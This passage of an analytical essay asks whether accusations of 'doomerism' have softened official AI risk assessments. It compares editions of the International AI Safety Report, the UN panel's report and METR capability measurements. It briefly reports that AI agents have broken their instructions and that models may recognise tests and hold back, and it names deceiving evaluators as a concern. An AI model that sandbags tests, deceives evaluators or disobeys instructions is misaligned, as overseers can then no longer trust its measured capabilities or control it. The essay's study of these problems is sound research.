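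Anthropic adapted to its accusers, at least in how it presented itself. When Sacks attacked the company in 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark called this "perplexing" and stressed that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Dario Amodei rebutted the charge in a long statement that used Vice President JD Vance's words (Fortune, 2025). Curi and Caputo write that Anthropic's leaders have also distanced themselves from effective altruism. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology."

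Borrowing a critic's words to win him over is a deliberate tactic, so it is not seepage. The tactic also did not change Dario Amodei's main message, since he repeated his warning to the Security Council a year later. Anthropic is a company that assessors examine, so its behaviour is much better evidence of how political pressure can affect public relations than of how it affects an evaluator's report.

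### Whether worried people hold back

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that people who worry about AI understate their concern in public. MIRI warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In its *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urged people, including those who work on AI policy, to say what they believe "loudly and often". He argued that if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will pick up on this and treat the belief as shameful, but that they are more likely to take the belief seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat.

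This resembles pluralistic ignorance, since worried people who keep quiet make their view look rarer than it is. Soares also suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for a sign that it would be badly received, which makes it harder for them to learn from the evidence. If so, the pressure would affect what they believe as well as what they say, as in the strong form of seepage.

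Readers of the essay disagreed about how common the problem is. One suggested that when worried people argue among themselves over the size of the risk, outsiders hear only vague uncertainty. Another doubted that this had much effect and knew nobody who spoke timidly to elected officials for that reason. A third found that hard to believe because they had met few people who consistently speak with conviction when the stakes feel high. A fourth admitted they had been more cautious in public than they now wished, and attributed much of this to advice to be careful.

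That admission is the closest parallel to Andrew Dessler's admission about his climate statements, but the pressure came from a different source. The reader was following advice from their own side and did not mention accusations from opponents. Movements often tell their members to sound reasonable, and someone who takes that advice may hedge without ever having met a hostile critic.

Soares's own impression is biased by his view that the danger is extreme. A colleague who honestly puts the risk at 10% may sound to him like someone concealing a much higher figure. Distinguishing the two would require knowing the colleague's private estimate.

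Surveys of AI experts have so far revealed more about what they believe than about what they suppress. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned about catastrophe. Some experts may therefore also make mild public statements because they have never studied the risk, rather than because they are hiding a strong view. The causal direction is uncertain, however, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

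Events in September 2026 could be a sign that many people had been holding back. Johnston describes them as a "preference cascade", in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves start to voice it once others do. As evidence, he cites polling in which AI's prominence in the public's mind rose more in one week than in the previous year. But the same rise would occur if Coxon's posts had made people worry for the first time. Also, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies were willing to endorse pacing AI development in July, before Coxon resigned, though joining a thousand colleagues takes less courage than speaking alone.

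Researchers could distinguish hidden worry from new worry by asking AI evaluators and people who write official reports for three estimates of an extreme risk: their private estimate, the one they would give in public, and their guess at their colleagues' average private estimate. A gap between the first two would be evidence of holding back, and a gap between the average private estimate and the average guess would be evidence of pluralistic ignorance. The researchers would have to keep the answers anonymous and ask about pressure from friends, employers and donors as well as from politicians. Repeating the survey after the next wave of attacks would show whether public estimates fall while private ones stay the same.

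## Whether AI assessments show the same effect

A change in AI assessments counts as seepage only if, like the "pause", it adopts language from critics and departs from earlier practice without a good scientific reason.

Few official texts are available to compare. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2024) published the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. The UN panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July 2026. All four came out before accusations of doomerism surged in September 2026, so they can show only the effect of earlier, milder pressure.

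### The claim that AI has hit a wall

The closest AI counterpart to the "pause" is the claim that progress has stalled. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of current methods, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in *Nautilus* magazine in March 2022. The idea became mainstream news in November 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor. Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the gains from scaling pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied on X that "there is no wall".

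Unlike Bob Carter, who had no part in producing the temperature record, Sutskever had helped to build the models he was talking about. His claim was also narrower than the headlines, since a company can run out of gains from one method and find them in another. It is doubtful that the first criterion is met, because insiders supplied part of the claim.

Expert doubt about progress also appeared in AI assessments before it made headlines. In May 2024 Bengio and colleagues wrote, "Some experts think a slowdown of progress is by far most likely", and reported that others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. They also gave the sceptics' reasons, such as the view that current systems lack causal reasoning and common sense, and that more computing power alone would not supply them.

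The January 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024, within a month of the headlines. It explained that scaling laws, which link a model's performance to the data and computing power used to train it, come from observation, so nothing guarantees that they will continue to hold. But it added that a breakdown "has not been scientifically established either, despite ongoing news reports". The writers had seen the claim, checked it against the evidence and declined to adopt it. Their key findings also said that advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid" and dropped the statement that some experts thought a slowdown by far most likely, whereas writers giving way to the news would have put more emphasis on a slowdown.

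Before the report was published, OpenAI released early results for a model called o3, and Bengio, as chair, added a note about them. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach. When the second edition appeared a year later, he spoke of "significant leaps in model capabilities", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

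By July 2026 the UN panel was writing that the improvement of AI capabilities "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". Anyone as strict about framing as Lewandowsky was about the "pause" might object to "has not slowed down", because it makes sense only as an answer to people who say that progress has slowed. But the panel did not name the supposed slowdown or treat it as something to explain, so it conceded much less than climate scientists did when they explained "the hiatus".

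"Potentially" is more interesting, because the chart beside it shows a clear acceleration. Elsewhere in the report, the panel wrote that progress was "in some areas accelerating" and that measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities". This variation in strength looks more like the result of several people writing the report than of fear of a label. The weaker versions also have a scientific justification. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024, but warned that it might not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

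### What the measurements showed

If AI progress had stalled in late 2024, later measurements should show it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A slowdown would appear as a longer doubling time of the time horizon. The table converts three doubling times into growth over a year with the formula 2^(12/d), where d is the doubling time in months.

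| Period | Doubling time (months) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2024, in the UN panel's chart | 6.6 | 3.5 times |
| From October 2024, in the same chart | 4.6 | 6.1 times |
| METR's update of November 2026 | 3.6 | 10 times |

The last row comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. So the speed-up began at almost exactly the time newspapers were reporting a stall. Results on other tests are consistent with this. According to the UN panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

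The claim that AI had stalled returned in August 2025, when many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. That month, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Progress had been slower than the very fast pace he had seen reasonable arguments for, and there had been no very large jumps. But it was still about 50% faster than before, so disappointment with GPT-5 did not justify the claim that AI had stalled.

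In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

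*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found a different problem. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. An increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked. It cannot account for the later growth, because the best models had reached about an hour by March 2025 and have been on the harder part of the scale ever since.

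The wall claim is therefore neither an accurate description of AI nor an example of seepage. Its only effect on the assessments was to prompt their writers to reject it.

### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute was to concentrate on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security", though the centre's remit stressed risks to national security.

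Critics of AI safety had been attacking the word "safety". Three days before the British announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". When US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced the American change, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

The new British name also departed from earlier usage. According to the glossary of the interim report, whose secretariat the institute had hosted, "safety" often meant preventing harm from AI, while "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's code. Stopping someone from using a chatbot to make a pathogen was therefore safety work under the earlier usage but became security work after February 2025. No research finding had prompted the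 change.

Both criteria seem to be met, yet this is not seepage, because ministers made the decision openly and for political reasons.

The change also does not fit the accusation of doomerism. The British institute moved towards mass-casualty weapons and away from everyday harms such as biased hiring software, whereas an institute trying to avoid the label "doomer" would have done the reverse. Complaints about censorship are a better match for what the British institute gave up.

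There was also a practical case for the new emphasis. The January 2025 edition notes that biological and chemical risks are difficult to assess fully because much of the relevant research is classified. An institute that works closely with security agencies may get to see some of it.

Seepage would be more plausible if scientists outside these institutes had started to use "security" in the new sense without being told to. Bengio's group kept "Safety" in the title of its 2026 edition, a year after the British change. The UN panel did put loss of control in a chapter called "Security, systems and environmental implications", but that chapter also covers electronic waste, and the heading looks like a way of dividing a large subject. The panel did not soften the text under it. The "unsolved problems" it describes there include making sure that AI agents behave as intended, do not deceive evaluators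 and remain controllable.

### Extreme risks from one edition to the next

An assessor who feared being called a doomer could also discuss extreme risks later in the report, give them less space, describe them in weaker terms or stress that experts disagree. The order and the amount of space are easy to check.

The summaries from May 2024, January 2025 and July 2026 all presented risks in nearly the same order, one that predates most of the accusations. They began with harms for which there was already evidence, such as scams, biased decisions and sexual deepfakes, and then turned to what more capable systems might do.

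The tables of contents of the two earlier texts give a rough measure of space.

| Subject | Pages, May 2024 | Share of risk chapter | Pages, January 2025 | Share of risk chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 3 | 11% | 10 | 10% |
| Biological and chemical dangers | 2 | 7% | 9 | 9% |
| Cyberattacks | 1 | 4% | 7 | 7% |
| Bias | 2 | 7% | 8 | 8% |
| Labour market | 3 | 11% | 9 | 9% |

The 2024 sections are so short that adding or removing one page changes a section's share by almost four percentage points, so none of the differences means much. Loss of control again took up a tenth of the chapter. The title of the section on biological and chemical dangers became blunter, changing from "Dual use science risks" to "Biological and chemical attacks". The 2026 edition concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, a scope that, if anything, favours the more extreme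 risks.

A change in wording might at first look like seepage. In May 2024 Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control in terms of "potential future scenarios", but in January 2025 they called the scenarios "hypothetical". Critics who want attention for present harms often call extreme risks hypothetical, so the new word could have come from them.

Pressure from critics probably does not explain the word "hypothetical" in the January edition. The writers had already used it several times in the interim report's section on loss of control. The January edition also strengthened another phrase. In May 2024 one group of experts saw loss of control as a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe, but by January the same group saw a "modest-likelihood" risk. Writers yielding to critics would be unlikely to strengthen a phrase in the same passage where they weakened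 a word.

Both editions reported the same broad consensus that AI at the time could not cause a loss of control, and wide disagreement about the future. In May 2024 the writers called the risk or its likelihood "highly contentious" three times in about three pages. This heavy hedging reflected a real division among experts. Some thought such scenarios implausible, others thought them likely, and they had no agreed method for deciding who was right.

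On biological weapons, the interim report found "no strong evidence" that current systems posed a risk. The January 2025 report cited experiments in which an AI system sometimes planned the production of biological weapons better than experts with internet access, and a company that had raised its own rating of the risk from "low" to "medium". The stronger language was appropriate because it followed stronger evidence.

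The best candidate for outside influence on tone is a dissent from within the project, by Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the expert panel. It was printed at the back of the interim report. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

The next edition was somewhat more optimistic. Its introduction added a statement that "most of the time, in most applications", AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. The interim report had already said that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable, and the January edition added a warning that uncertainty could "evoke fatalism" and make AI seem like something that happens to people. Both additions address Seoighe's worry fairly directly. Seoighe was still on the panel, and the contents page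 no longer listed a section for differing views.

This sequence does not show that Seoighe's complaint caused the changes. The project had also invited comments from companies and civil society groups, some of which may have said the same thing. Even if his complaint did cause the changes, they would be a poor example of seepage. He objected openly as an appointed reviewer, whose role was to influence the text. His point about fatalism was reasonable, and the passages on extreme risks did not become weaker.

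### Looking for overstatement

Pressure to warn more loudly should also affect assessments, and the UN panel's report shows some signs of this. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may lead to ineffective or unnecessary measures, while waiting for better evidence may leave it too late to act. The UN panel used the same term in its summary but described only the danger of waiting. A reader of that summary will conclude that governments should act now.

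The summary also states that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it omits the range of expert opinion on loss of control that Bengio's group had given. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements, but its report instead carries a general disclaimer that no member need endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which points any of the 40 members disputed. The panel lists "exponential acceleration of the technology" as a possible long-term future without saying how likely it is.

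There are innocent explanations for all of this. The report was preliminary, a summary has little room for dissent, and the evidence of AI agents breaking their instructions had grown since 2025. Bengio's role in both projects is enough to explain why both use the term "evidence dilemma". Still, if the panel had instead left out the danger of waiting and kept the danger of acting too soon, a proponent of the seepage hypothesis would have quickly noticed the omission.

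METR's graph has been overstated more by its admirers than by METR. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people repeatedly posting it on X, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with what OpenAI and Google had published about AI's use in their own research. At an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and his comparison is a good reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast about anyone's job. It is weaker evidence about METR's own measurements, because the largest gaps he found, of more than 100 times, were with another group's forecast.

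METR has also been open about the weaknesses in its measurements. In March 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. This strong caveat is justified because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. For the November update, METR added longer tasks and some that require judgment, and the models did worse on those. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful.

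Individual assessors have erred on the low side as well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within two months she was working at METR and, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), called her software forecasts "much too conservative". Cotra has written about the dangers of advanced AI for years, so fear of sounding alarmist probably didn't cause the error. She had mostly extended the past trend, but the trend had steepened. METR's November figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours, so her January forecast may turn out better than she thought in March, although METR measured that figure on a new and harder set of tasks.

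### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, drew on the history of tobacco, global warming and industrial chemicals to ask whether companies might promote doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) to avoid regulation. He thought most of the scepticism at the time was honest intellectual debate, but he saw a strong potential for companies to politicise it. He expected them to succeed if they tried, because the subject is so uncertain and there are plenty of sceptics to quote.

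Baum was right that AI risk would become political, but his comparison with fossil fuel companies has held up less well. The heads of AI companies warn that their products might end civilisation, and they can gain from fear as well as from hope. Oil companies did not sell their products this way. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a claim favouring industry will be reassuring. Baum was also writing about how doubt affects the public and policy, which leaves open whether it changes what experts themselves write.

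The measurements differ even more. Climate scientists had more than a century of temperatures and a physical theory of what to expect, so they could say that 15 years were too few to judge the trend. METR's series starts in 2019, nobody has a theory of how fast AI should improve, and tests become less informative as models master them. When someone treats a few disappointing months as the end of progress, an assessor can reply that the period is short but cannot cite an established convention for how long is enough, which makes the second criterion hard to apply.

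AI evaluators also depend on developers for evidence, whereas climate scientists do not need oil companies' cooperation to measure temperatures. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check them against the redacted evidence. In climate science, anyone can download the temperatures and repeat the calculation, as Risbey and his colleagues did. The UN panel also warned that AI models may recognise a test and hold back, whereas measuring the atmosphere does not change how it behaves.

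Disagreement among AI experts is real, and critics often take part in the assessments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, belonged to the writing group of the January 2025 edition, and Arvind Narayanan, his co-author on that subject, was a senior adviser. When such people argue for caution about a claim, their caution is part of the expert opinion that the report is meant to describe, which was rarely true of climate contrarians' objections.

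A last difficulty is that AI advances quickly, so an assessment can be accurate when its writers finish but too mild by the time it is published, as happened within weeks in the winter of 2024–25. Anyone who compares the text with today's models will find understatement nearly everywhere and may blame it on pressure, so a fair comparison uses only the evidence the writers had.

### Rating drafts and dating words

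Researchers have a good opportunity to test this, because the UN panel published its preliminary report two months before the wave of accusations in September 2026, and the United Nations expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. They could take statements from both reports, remove anything that reveals the date, and ask AI specialists to rate each statement from –3 (much too weak for the evidence) to +3 (much too strong). The specialists would need a summary of the evidence available when the writers finished each report. Unlike the economists who judged a disguised claim about warming, these raters would have to know the subject, because they would be judging whether the words fit the evidence.

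Ratings could also drift for reasons that have nothing to do with critics, such as a new editor. The researchers should therefore rate some subjects that critics attacked, such as loss of control, and some that they mostly ignored, such as how well AI works in different languages. The effect to look for is

(attacked, 2027 – attacked, 2026) – (ignored, 2027 – ignored, 2026).

If the average rating fell by 0.8 for loss of control and by 0.3 for languages, the extra fall of 0.5 would suggest that accusations of doomerism had made the panel more timid. A rise would suggest pressure in the other direction. The panel could make the test much better by sharing its drafts, because a statement that became weaker between drafts without new evidence is a stronger sign of timidity than a difference between two reports.

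Such ratings would not show where the weaker words came from. To find out, researchers would have to trace each term by date through blogs, news, company statements, research papers and assessments, which the seepage paper's critics said it had failed to do for "pause". They should include terms used by people who warn about AI as well as by people who mock the warnings. A term would be a candidate for seepage if critics used it first, it then replaced an older term in the assessments, and nobody had given a reason for the change. "Hypothetical" already fails this test, and "wall" never entered the assessments' own account of AI. For terms that pass, the researchers could ask the writers why they made the change while they still remember.
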